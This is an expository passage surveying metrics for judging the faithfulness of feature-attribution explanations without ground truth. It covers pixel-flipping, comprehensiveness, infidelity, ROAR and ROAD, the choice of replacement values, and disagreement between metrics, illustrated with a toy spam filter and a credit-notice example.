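# Estimating the quality of model explanations without ground truth: faithfulness metrics, random and inverse comparisons, and their errors

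## What a quality score measures, and which spread is meant

Explainable artificial intelligence tries to show people why a model gave a particular output. Its most common tool is the feature attribution, a list of numbers with one for each feature of the input, such as a pixel in an image or a field in a loan application. A large number means that the feature mattered a lot to that output. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, produce attributions by running the model on altered copies of the input, while Integrated Gradients uses the model's derivatives.

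Explanation methods often disagree. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) used four methods to explain a neural network's classification of one patient as diabetic. SHAP gave the patient's body mass index a negative number, meaning evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients gave it a positive one. Anyone who has to show the patient one of these explanations needs a way to choose among them.

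Researchers usually choose between explanations using a quality metric, a formula that scores each explanation. Most such metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does on a given input. But nobody has the correct attribution to compare against, and a score of 0.45 could be excellent for one input and mediocre for another.

### Model, explanation and score

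In the notation of *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025), a classifier f takes an input x with D features and returns a probability for each class. The predicted class ŷ is the one with the highest probability. An explanation method Φ takes x, f and ŷ and returns an attribution e, which consists of D numbers. A metric Ψ takes e, x, f and ŷ and returns a single number, the quality score q(e). Higher scores are better throughout.

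For example, suppose a toy spam filter counts three words, "prize", "free" and "click", and sets the probability of spam at 0.1 plus 0.1 for each occurrence, up to nine occurrences. Email A contains "prize" three times, "free" twice and "click" once, so the filter outputs 0.7. For linear models like this one, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) suggests multiplying each feature's coefficient by its value, which gives the attribution (0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

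Scoring that attribution requires knowing what the filter outputs when words are missing. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are kept. Chen and colleagues compare it to a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up that day. In the spam filter, removing a word means setting its count to zero, so the output for email A is 0.1 with no words, 0.4 with "prize" alone, 0.6 with "prize" and "free", and 0.7 with all three words. Zero is a natural replacement for the count of a missing word but not for a patient's blood pressure, and the choice of replacement can change the result a lot.

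Pixel-flipping, a widely used faithfulness metric, puts the features back in order of attributed importance and averages the model's output along the way. For email A, the outputs are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, so the score is 0.45. An attribution scores higher if it ranks the influential words first, because the output then rises earlier.

Many explanation methods use the value function too. The best known summary of it is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Add the features one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature i arrives; that change is its marginal contribution. The Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all possible orders. Written as a sum over the sets S that leave out i, it is

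φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (D − |S| − 1)! / D! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the plain spam filter, order makes no difference, so the Shapley values for email A are again 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the filter added an extra 0.1 whenever "prize" and "free" occurred together, that 0.1 would go to whichever of the two words came later in the order. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each value would rise by 0.05. The values would become 0.35, 0.25 and 0.1, which sum to 0.7, the difference between the output with all the words (0.8) and the output with none (0.1).

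*Explaining by Removing* (2020) classifies many explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise each feature's influence. Some metrics also remove features, and a method may score well partly because it alters inputs in the same way as the metric. Rawal and colleagues suspect that some common metrics simply favour particular methods.

### Why there is no answer key

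Some benchmarks treat a linear model's coefficients as the correct explanation. Rawal and colleagues object that the coefficients are the same for every input, whereas an explanation of one prediction should depend on that input. For example, the spam filter's three coefficients are all 0.1, so this "ground truth" would rate the three words as equally important even in an email that contains "prize" five times and the others once each.

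The ground truth for faithfulness is the set of features that influence the model's prediction, even if some of them are spurious. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes these from the features that determine the label in the world. In principle, one could find the influential features by removing them and observing how the output changes. On real data, though, removing a feature means replacing it with something else, and the altered input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem by building artificial datasets whose parts can be removed cleanly. This provides a ground truth for models trained on such data, but not for a hospital's existing network.

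Some of the difficulty would remain even with full access to the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-feature example. Let Y be the target, let X₂ be noise unrelated to Y, and let X₁ = Y − X₂. The best linear model adds the two features, so the noise cancels and the output is exactly Y. Two people who have read the whole model could reasonably disagree about whether it "uses" X₂. X₂ has the same weight as X₁, and removing it would spoil the prediction, but it is statistically independent of both the target and the model's output. Haufe and colleagues blame the field's habit of defining methods only by their algorithms, without first stating what a correct result would be, so that the algorithm ends up defining importance.

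An attribution is also itself ambiguous. Readers may take it as a prediction of how much the output would change if each feature changed, a ranking of the features, or a selection of the top few. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness is therefore underspecified, because it requires an explanation to be accurate without fixing what the explanation is taken to mean. They prove that three established metrics can each rank some pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others, even for the same output of the same model. They argue that neither metric has to be faulty when two disagree, and that the choice between them must depend on what the explanation is for.

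We can check a classifier's predictions against labelled test data, but we have no correct explanations to check its explanations against. Since a metric takes the explanation as its input, we can't check the quality score either. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Challenge of Unverifiability. For example, we can verify that email A's ranking scores 0.45 under pixel-flipping, but not that 0.45 measures faithfulness.

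Hedström and colleagues distinguish validity, whether a metric measures what it should, from reliability, whether it gives consistent results under consistent conditions. Reliability can be tested without ground truth, and their MetaQuantus framework does this. A metric could pass and still give consistently wrong scores. Hedström and colleagues add that only perfect knowledge of the model would yield ground truth. That seems slightly optimistic, because in the example of Haufe and colleagues the model is fully known but importance is still undefined.

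### The same score on two inputs

Since no absolute standard is available, the practical alternative is to compare an explanation with others that could have been given for the same output. Eiras-Franco and colleagues illustrate the need for this with two inputs whose explanations get identical pixel-flipping scores. The first explanation is better than most of the alternatives for its input, while the second is only average for its own. A user who sees only the scores cannot tell which explanation is average, and so has no reason to look for a better one for the second input, where better ones are easy to find.

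The spam filter shows the same effect. Email B contains "prize" five times and "free" and "click" once each, so the filter outputs 0.8. Suppose a somewhat faulty method returns the attribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.1), which ranks "free" above "prize". The outputs at successive steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.45, the same as for email A. Three words have only six possible rankings, so all of them are easy to score.

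| Ranking, most important first | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|
| prize, free, click | **0.450** | 0.550 |
| prize, click, free | 0.425 | 0.550 |
| free, prize, click | 0.425 | **0.450** |
| free, click, prize | 0.375 | 0.350 |
| click, prize, free | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| click, free, prize | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Average of all six | 0.400 | 0.450 |

The explanation of email A is the best available. The explanation of email B has exactly the average score, and moving "prize" to the front would raise it by 0.1.

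### Two distributions of quality

"The spread of explanation quality" can mean two different things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The distribution over explanations holds the model, the input and the output fixed and varies the explanation. Each column of the table is one such distribution. It helps in deciding whether to look for a better explanation of this output. Its width matters as well as its centre. Eiras-Franco and colleagues scored every possible ranking of the features for five inputs from Avila, a dataset with ten features. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.191 for a fully trained network and 0.001 for the same architecture before any training. An advantage of 0.01 over the average explanation would therefore be trivial for the trained network but very large relative to the spread for the untrained one. It would also be fairly meaningless for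 the untrained network, which has learned nothing to explain.

The distribution across inputs shows how quality varies from one input to another when the explanation method is fixed. It helps someone decide how far to trust the method on the inputs it will be used for. Rawal and colleagues write q for the quality on one input and Q for the average over a dataset. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, likewise define faithfulness at a single input and then average it over the inputs that arise in practice. The average therefore depends on where the system is used, and a new setting may call for a new assessment. In their example, explanations of an animal recogniser might safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

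Q is an average, so a method that scores 0.45 on every input has the same Q as one that scores 0.7 on half of them and 0.2 on the other half. Most people would want a warning before relying on the second method. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks an estimated quality score for each input and withholds both the prediction and its explanation when the score falls below a threshold. In the paper's benchmark tests, the least faithful 10% of explanations count as low quality, so the cut-off comes from the distribution across inputs.

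The two distributions are not interchangeable. A cut-off on the raw pixel-flipping score would treat emails A and B alike, although a better explanation exists only for B. The variation across inputs also does not come entirely from the method. The average ranking, which does not depend on the method, scores 0.40 on email A and 0.45 on email B, partly because the filter is more confident that B is spam.

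### Counting explanations and comparing orderings

The full distribution of scores over all possible explanations would show where a given score stands, and it can be computed for small inputs. Pixel-flipping depends only on the order in which an attribution ranks the features, so (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (30, 2, 1) get the same score. Such a metric gives at most D! distinct scores for D features, where D! = D × (D − 1) × … × 1. Ties can reduce that number, as in email B, which has six rankings but three distinct scores. Nine features allow 362,880 rankings and ten allow 3,628,800, and Eiras-Franco and colleagues scored all of them for a handful of inputs. Twenty features allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which would take about 77,000 years at a million scores a second, and even a tiny image has hundreds of pixels. If a metric also uses the sizes of the attributions, there is no finite list of explanations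 to score.

Except in toy cases, a user has to estimate an explanation's standing from a few comparisons. A good estimate should at least rank explanations in nearly the same order as the original score q does. Two standard statistics measure this agreement, and both run from −1 for exactly reversed orders to 1 for identical ones.

Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that two lists order the same way, minus the share they order oppositely. If 85% of pairs agree and 15% don't, tau is 0.7. Spearman's rho replaces each value with its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, so one item far out of place counts heavily. Suppose q puts four explanations in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. An estimate that swaps the top two gets a tau of 0.67 and a rho of 0.8. An estimate that moves the worst explanation to the top, giving 4, 1, 2, 3, orders half of the pairs correctly,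 so tau is 0, but rho is −0.2.

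## Choosing a faithfulness metric

Nearly all faithfulness metrics assume that altering a feature that matters to the model should change the model's output. They differ in which features they alter and in how they turn the changes in output into a score. As *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes, a metric may alter features one at a time or as a set, and it may alter either the features that the explanation marks as important or all the others. These choices can decide which of two explanations gets the better score.

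### Adding or removing features in order

Email A's pixel-flipping score of 0.45 came from the insertion form of the metric, which puts features back. Write N for the set of all D features and Tₘ for the m features that the explanation ranks highest. Then

insertion score = [ v(T₀) + v(T₁) + … + v(T_D) ] / (D + 1),

and higher is better. (Eiras-Franco and colleagues divide by D instead of D + 1, which rescales every score equally.) The deletion form starts with the full input and removes the most important features first:

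deletion score = [ v(N∖T₀) + v(N∖T₁) + … + v(N∖T_D) ] / (D + 1),

where N∖Tₘ means all the features except the top m. Here lower is better, because a good ranking makes the output fall early. For email A the outputs are 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so the deletion score is 0.35.

Each word in the spam filter adds a fixed amount, so the two scores for email A always sum to 0.8 and rank explanations in the same order. They can rank explanations differently when features interact. Deletion can also start with the least important features. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, point out that a full run of this deletion is equivalent to inserting the most important features first, because both use the same altered inputs.

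Either form takes D + 1 model calls. That is few for an email, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 50,000, so evaluators usually remove pixels in batches or group them into segments. Gevaert and colleagues also stop after deleting 15% of the pixels, because removing more makes the image less like the images the model was trained on.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from work on text classifiers. They score a set of features R, usually the top k of an attribution:

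comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N∖R), where higher is better;
sufficiency = v(N) − v(R), where lower is better.

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when the chosen features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those features are kept. The name "sufficiency" can be confusing, because a low score means that the features do suffice. Each metric takes two model calls.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, average comprehensiveness and sufficiency over every set size from 0 to D. Averaged comprehensiveness is then v(N) minus the deletion score, and averaged sufficiency is v(N) minus the insertion score. For email A, these are 0.35 and 0.25. For any one output, the averaged versions therefore rank explanations the same way as the two forms of pixel-flipping. Subtracting averaged sufficiency from averaged comprehensiveness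 gives insertion minus deletion.

### Comparing attributions with changes in output

The other main family of metrics compares the attribution numbers with what the model does. The simplest is the faithfulness estimate. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that read documents, computes it by removing each of the D features on its own, recording the change in output, and taking the Pearson correlation between the attributions and the changes. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs come to lying on a rising straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. The metric requires D + 1 model calls.

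This metric separates the two emails that pixel-flipping could not. Removing the words of email A one at a time lowers the output by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which matches the attribution (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so the faithfulness estimate is 1. For email B, the drops are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and their correlation with the faulty attribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.1) is −0.19.

Removing one feature at a time fails when features are redundant. Zhou and Shah give the example of a film review with the words "great, superb and beautiful". A sentiment classifier would still classify the review as positive if any one of these words were removed, so all three could look unimportant.

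Faithfulness correlation deals with this by removing several features at once. As Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it, the evaluator fixes a subset size, draws random subsets S of that size, and computes

corr over S of ( Σᵢ∈S eᵢ , v(N) − v(N∖S) ).

The sum of the attributions in a subset should correlate with the drop in output when that subset is removed, and a higher correlation is again better. Gevaert and colleagues call the same calculation Sensitivity-n and run it with 100 random subsets, which takes 101 model calls.

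Monotonicity correlation repeatedly replaces each feature with random values and records how much the output worsens or varies. The score is the Spearman correlation between these effects and the absolute values of the attributions, and higher is better. Ten features with 100 draws each would take 1,000 model calls. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) and *GLEAMS* (2024) call this correlation "monotonicity", whereas *DocXEval* uses that word for whether the output keeps rising as one adds features from the least to the most important.

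Infidelity, which *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced, treats the attribution as a forecast. Subtract a random perturbation I from the input, multiply each attribution by the change in its feature, and add up the products. This sum, e·I, is the predicted drop in output. Infidelity is the average squared error of the prediction:

infidelity = E[ ( e·I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ].

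Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Gevaert and colleagues use 1,000 perturbations per explanation, following the original implementation. They also multiply e·I by a fitted scaling factor, so that only the proportions of the attributions affect the score.

The infidelity formula is easy to misread because it treats attributions as changes in output per unit of input. The attribution with zero infidelity for email A is therefore (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the filter's coefficients. The attribution (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) would have zero infidelity only if the input recorded each word as present or absent. The choice of perturbation matters at least as much. The 2019 paper shows that many existing explanation methods are optimal for infidelity under some particular perturbation, so this choice can nearly determine which method scores best.

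| Metric | Better | Model calls | What it uses | Random element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping, insertion | higher | D + 1 | ranking | none |
| Pixel-flipping, deletion | lower | D + 1 | ranking | none |
| Comprehensiveness, top k | higher | 2 | top k features | none |
| Sufficiency, top k | lower | 2 | top k features | none |
| Faithfulness estimate | higher | D + 1 | values | none |
| Faithfulness correlation | higher | subsets + 1 | values | feature subsets |
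| Monotonicity correlation | higher | D × draws | ranking of absolute values | replacement values |
| Infidelity | lower | perturbations + 1 | values | perturbations |

One reverses the sign of a lower-is-better metric to use it as a quality score q. The "none" entries apply when the replacement for removed features is fixed; random replacements would make those metrics noisy too.

### Ranking or values, fixed or random

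Zhou and Shah call a metric value-agnostic if any two attributions with the same ranking get the same score. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and pixel-flipping are value-agnostic. The faithfulness estimate also depends on the attribution values. On email A, it is 1 for the attribution (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) but 0.88 for (30, 2, 1), which has the same ranking.

A small change to a formula can determine whether a metric uses the attributions' values or only their ranking. Zhou and Shah's "deletion rank correlation" is the faithfulness estimate with Spearman correlation in place of Pearson, so it uses only the ranking. Monotonicity correlation also uses a ranking, but of absolute values, so a feature with attribution −0.4 comes ahead of one with 0.3, whereas pixel-flipping puts it behind. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sorts ten metrics by the same distinction and classes monotonicity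 correlation as value-based, because the version it uses adds up attributions within groups of features.

This distinction matters when comparing an explanation with other possible ones. A random alternative for a ranking-only metric is a shuffled order, but a value-sensitive metric also requires choosing the alternative's values, and the result depends on that choice. The simplest choice is to shuffle the explanation's own values. The faithfulness estimate then averages exactly 0 over all the shuffles, which gives it a fixed reference point. Pixel-flipping has no such fixed average, as the different column averages for emails A and B showed.

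Randomness matters because a noisy metric gives the same explanation a different score on each run. Bhatt and colleagues warn that their sampled subsets may not give an accurate estimate. With 100 subsets, a correlation of 0.3 has a standard error of roughly 0.09, so two explanations with true scores of 0.30 and 0.35 could easily be ranked in the wrong order. Eiras-Franco and colleagues found that their inverse comparison brings almost no benefit with faithfulness correlation, which they attribute to this instability. Gevaert and colleagues reduced the noise by removing whole image segments instead of scattered pixels, and the reduction was largest on large images.

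A remedy that takes less computation is to score every explanation on the same subsets. In faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate and infidelity, the changes in output do not depend on the explanation. An evaluator who stores these changes can score a thousand explanations of one output with the same model runs needed to score one, and much of the sampling noise cancels when comparing them. Pixel-flipping generally needs new model runs for each explanation, because a new ranking produces new altered inputs.

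### Retraining the model

With any of these metrics, a model might fail on an altered input because the input is strange rather than because an important feature is gone. Remove and Retrain (ROAR) is designed to rule this out. It takes every image in a dataset and removes the pixels the explanation method ranks as most important. It then trains a new model on the altered images and measures that model's accuracy. If the explanation method is good, accuracy should fall quickly.

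Gevaert and colleagues leave ROAR out of their benchmark because they think it measures something different. The retrained model can learn to use parts of the image that the original model ignored, so ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data rather than the original model's reasons for its predictions.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that ROAR can also fail because the shape or position of the removed region reveals the answer. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object and ROAR blanks it out, but the new model can still infer the answer from the position of the blank, so accuracy stays high and the explanation gets a bad score. To measure how much this matters in practice, the researchers trained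 a network on only the shapes of the regions removed from images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. With the shapes from one variant of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network that saw the full images.

Remove and Debias (ROAD) hides the removed region by setting each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, and adding a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the equations for all of them together. With this filling, retraining hardly changed the ranking of eight explanation methods. The rankings with and without retraining had a Spearman correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one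 method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

ROAR only scores a method over a whole dataset, so it cannot compare one explanation of an output with its alternatives. An evaluator can use ROAD's filling rule within pixel-flipping on a single image, but the rule relies on neighbouring pixels being alike, which makes it unsuitable for most tabular data.

### What localization and robustness metrics measure

Localization metrics measure how much of an attribution falls inside a region of interest, such as the outline of a skin lesion. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) observes that they suit images better than tables, which have no spatial layout. They also don't measure faithfulness. For example, Zhou and Shah mention that a skin cancer detector may rely on surgical markings on the skin. A faithful explanation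 of that detector would highlight the markings and score badly because it missed the lesion.

Robustness metrics measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Max-sensitivity, for example, perturbs the input many times, reruns the explanation method each time and reports the largest change. Gevaert and colleagues use 50 perturbations, so a slow method takes a long time to evaluate. The result describes the method rather than any single explanation. It also doesn't measure accuracy, since a method that returns the same numbers for every input would be perfectly robust.

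### Why metrics disagree

Gevaert and colleagues scored 14 explanation methods on eight image datasets and found that most metrics correlated only weakly with each other. Versions of the same metric with different replacement values agreed much better, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.92 on ImageNet. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), summarising an earlier study, reports that the method that ranks highest on one metric often ranks lowest on another.

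One possible reason that faithfulness metrics disagree is measurement error. On this view, they all measure the same quantity imperfectly, and better metrics would agree. The ROAD experiments offer some support for this. They ranked eight explanation methods in two ways, by removing the most important pixels first and by removing the least important first. When the removed pixels were filled with a constant value, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0. Better filling raised it to about 0.6, so a good part of the disagreement came from the constant filling value. However, Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method can be particularly good at finding irrelevant pixels.

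Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which there is no error to remove. A model has four features, each present or absent, and its score is 20 when all are present. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. But the features interact strongly. Removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the score to 1, and the score is 0 when fewer than two features are present. The table compares three attributions for the full input. The first three metrics are from Shanklin and colleagues' example, and the pixel-flipping averages follow from the same model.

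| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency, top 2 (lower) | Comprehensiveness, top 2 (higher) | Deletion (lower) | Insertion (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 | **6.8** | 8.0 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 | 8.4 | **9.2** |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** | 7.8 | 8.6 |

The first attribution predicts the effect of each single removal exactly, but its top two features do almost nothing on their own. The second attribution's top two features are the best pair to keep, and the third's are the best pair to remove. Even closely related metrics rank the attributions differently. Comprehensiveness for the top two features ranks the third attribution best, while deletion, which averages over all set sizes, ranks the first best.

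Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices within each metric. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the metric runs the model. The assessment is what counts as a favourable result on one altered input, such as a large drop in output or a small prediction error. The aggregation combines the results, usually by a mean and sometimes by a correlation. Infidelity takes the mean of squared errors over random perturbations. Faithfulness correlation alters random subsets of features, all of the same size, and computes the Pearson correlation between the drops in output and the subsets' summed attributions. Comprehensiveness for the top k features uses only one altered input, so it needs no aggregation.

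They rebuild eight metrics in this form and argue that the differences are not errors, because each rebuilt metric ranks explanations exactly as the original does and the metrics still define different quantities. This argument is not quite decisive, because mercury and electrical thermometers also measure different quantities, yet both indicate temperature. Someone who believes in a single underlying faithfulness could say the same of comprehensiveness and infidelity, but would then have to say which of the three attributions in the table is the most faithful, and full knowledge of the model doesn't settle that.

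This conclusion is compatible with Guo and colleagues' proof that one explanation can be optimal on all ten of their metrics at once. The proof assumes that some attribution orders all sets of features correctly, so that a set with a larger total attribution always causes a larger change when removed. The spam filter meets this condition because its words contribute separately, but the four-feature model cannot meet it. Features 3 and 4 cause the smallest drops individually, so they would need the smallest attributions, yet removing them together lowers the score by 19, compared with 14 for features 1 and 2. Metrics can therefore agree perfectly when features act roughly independently, but strong interactions can make them disagree.

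### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give notice of the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for writing these notices proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and the notice names the few with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to choosing the notice that scores best on a variant of faithfulness correlation.

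The purpose of the notice determines some of the choices within that metric. An applicant wants to know why they were denied rather than approved, so the reference should be someone who only just qualified. One method in the official guidance similarly compares the applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published example uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of each predictor.

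Choosing which factors to report is harder when they interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the two interacting factors and give the other factors their full 3 and 2.5, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

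Sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ in the same way. Under sufficiency, the best pair to keep is missed payments and inquiries, which account for 5.5 points by themselves. Under comprehensiveness, the best pair to remove is missed payments and one of the interacting factors, which takes away 7 points. The first pair should go to someone who wants to know what was enough to raise the risk, and the second to someone who wants to know what to fix.

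But single corrections are not the right standard everywhere. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, fixing only one when both are bad leaves the penalty in place, so a measure based on single corrections would attribute the penalty to neither. The law requires accurate reasons but does not specify how to divide a joint effect, so the lender has to defend its choice.

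### Matching the metric to the claim

A practical way to choose a metric is to start from what readers will infer from the explanation. If they will infer from five highlighted words that the decision depended on them, the natural metric is comprehensiveness with k = 5. If they will infer that those words were enough for the decision, sufficiency fits better. A full ranking calls for pixel-flipping because different readers may use different numbers of features from it, with deletion to measure dependence and insertion to measure sufficiency.

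If readers will use the numbers themselves, a metric that checks only their ranking is too lenient, because it would accept (30, 2, 1) for email A. The faithfulness estimate tests whether the numbers are proportional to the effects of single changes, and faithfulness correlation does the same for joint changes. Infidelity without the scaling factor also tests the numbers' absolute size, if the perturbations resemble the changes the reader is considering.

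Metrics can also be chosen statistically. Gevaert and colleagues suggest running a pilot study and keeping the metrics that rank methods consistently from image to image and correlate little with one another. Their ImageNet demonstration used 64 images for this. The procedure filters out noisy or redundant metrics, but a very consistent metric can still measure a property that nobody claims the explanations have. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. This is sensible when an explanation has several uses, though averaging the metrics into one score would hide the disagreement.

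It is best to choose the metric before seeing the scores. Each of the three attributions for the four-feature model scores best on at least one metric, so a developer who chose the metric afterwards could justify any of the three.

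## Choosing how to remove features

Almost every metric in the previous section involves removing features, but most models cannot accept an input with missing values. An image classifier needs a colour for every pixel and a credit model needs a number in every field, so evaluators have to replace each feature they remove with something else. For images, common choices are black, the dataset's average colour, noise, a blurred copy of the region, or new content from a generative model. For text, evaluators can delete the word, replace it with a special mask token, or set its numerical representation to zero. Papers often call the replacement a baseline.

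### When the altered input is strange

Any of these replacements can produce an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the data the model learned from. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a full brain scan. Blacking out regions away from the tumour changes the classifier's answer to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. A metric that used this altered scan would treat the blacked-out regions as evidence for the tumour, when the black patches themselves pushed the classifier towards "healthy". Sridhar and colleagues measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on intact inputs and on inputs with randomly chosen features missing.

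The same effect can make a random ranking look better than a real explanation. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, masked pixels in photographs and recorded how fast an image classifier's output fell. At first, it fell faster when they masked random pixels than when they masked the pixels chosen by Grad-CAM, an explanation method that highlights whole regions. Random masking leaves a speckled image, which is unusual input for the network even if the object is still easy to make out. Masking random pixels within the area that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered the output faster than either Grad-CAM's own order or fully random masking, so the speckle and the lost information both contributed.

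The output on a speckled image is also a fact about the model, so one could argue that there is no error here. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, partly agree, accepting that for a single trained model the replacement plainly caused the drop. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and it learned nothing about kinds of input that never appeared there. Suppose someone trains the language model BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then evaluates explanations by replacing words with the mask token. Every altered input is the mask token alone, which never appeared in the sentiment data. The output for it depends largely on the starting weights and training settings, so a second training run could give quite different scores.

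### Different replacements favour different rankings

The choice of replacement would matter even if it never produced strange inputs, because it determines what the original input is compared with. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_Dx_D + b.

With zero replacement, removing feature i lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ. The feature that goes at step k was still present in the k outputs before that, so the deletion outputs add up to

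constant + Σₖ k × (wx for the feature removed at step k).

A lower deletion score is better, so the features with the largest products wᵢxᵢ should be removed first. Any method that ranks features by this product, known as gradient times input, is therefore optimal. On a linear model, these methods include occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and records the drop in output, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

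In their second case, removing a feature means adding a random number between 0 and 1 to it. This changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, which depends on the gradient wᵢ but not on the input value xᵢ. Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients, which rank features by wᵢ, now get the best deletion score. This gets the direction wrong, because positive noise raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so the ranking that removes the smallest weights first gets the lowest expected score. Plain gradients would win if the noise lowered features on average, for example if it ranged from −1 to 0. If the noise averaged zero, all rankings would tie in expectation. The proof still shows that the choice of replacement affects which information is useful for scoring well, since the input values matter in the first case but not in the second.

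In the spam filter, adding this noise to a word count raises the expected output by 0.05, so "removing" words from email A would make it look more like spam. Every ranking would get the same expected deletion score, 0.775.

More ordinary replacements can also produce conflicting scores. For a linear model, the best deletion ranking orders features by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where rᵢ is the value that replaces feature i. Suppose the evaluator replaces each word count with its training average, which is three for "prize", one for "free" and zero for "click". Email A also contains "prize" three times, so removing that word now changes nothing. The ranking "prize", "free", "click" scores 0.35 under zero replacement, the best possible deletion score, but 0.625 under average replacement, the worst possible. Both scores are correct, because "prize" matters most compared with an empty email and not at all compared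 with an average one.

### Deletion and insertion on real images

Picard and colleagues tested over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The replacements for removed features included noise, single values such as zero or the mean, shuffled or locally averaged pixels, and versions of the image that keep part of its frequency spectrum. How the methods ranked on the deletion metric depended greatly on the replacement.

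Insertion rankings were much steadier across 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations, but insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values. To measure how unusual each altered image was, the researchers took the distance between the network's internal activations for that image and those for the nearest training image. They report that on average 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score comes from fairly normal ones. The 80% is best read as "most", because the plot's caption uses the same number as a cut-off for how much of the score to highlight. They think insertion rankings are stable because the highest scores go to whichever method makes the image look normal to the network in the fewest steps. In Hedström and colleagues' terms, that would make insertion reliable but not valid.

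Sometimes the replacement for removed features changes only the top of the ranking, which still matters to someone choosing a single method. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, the same two explanation methods consistently had the strongest deletion scores, but their order depended on the replacement.

### Removing information while keeping inputs normal

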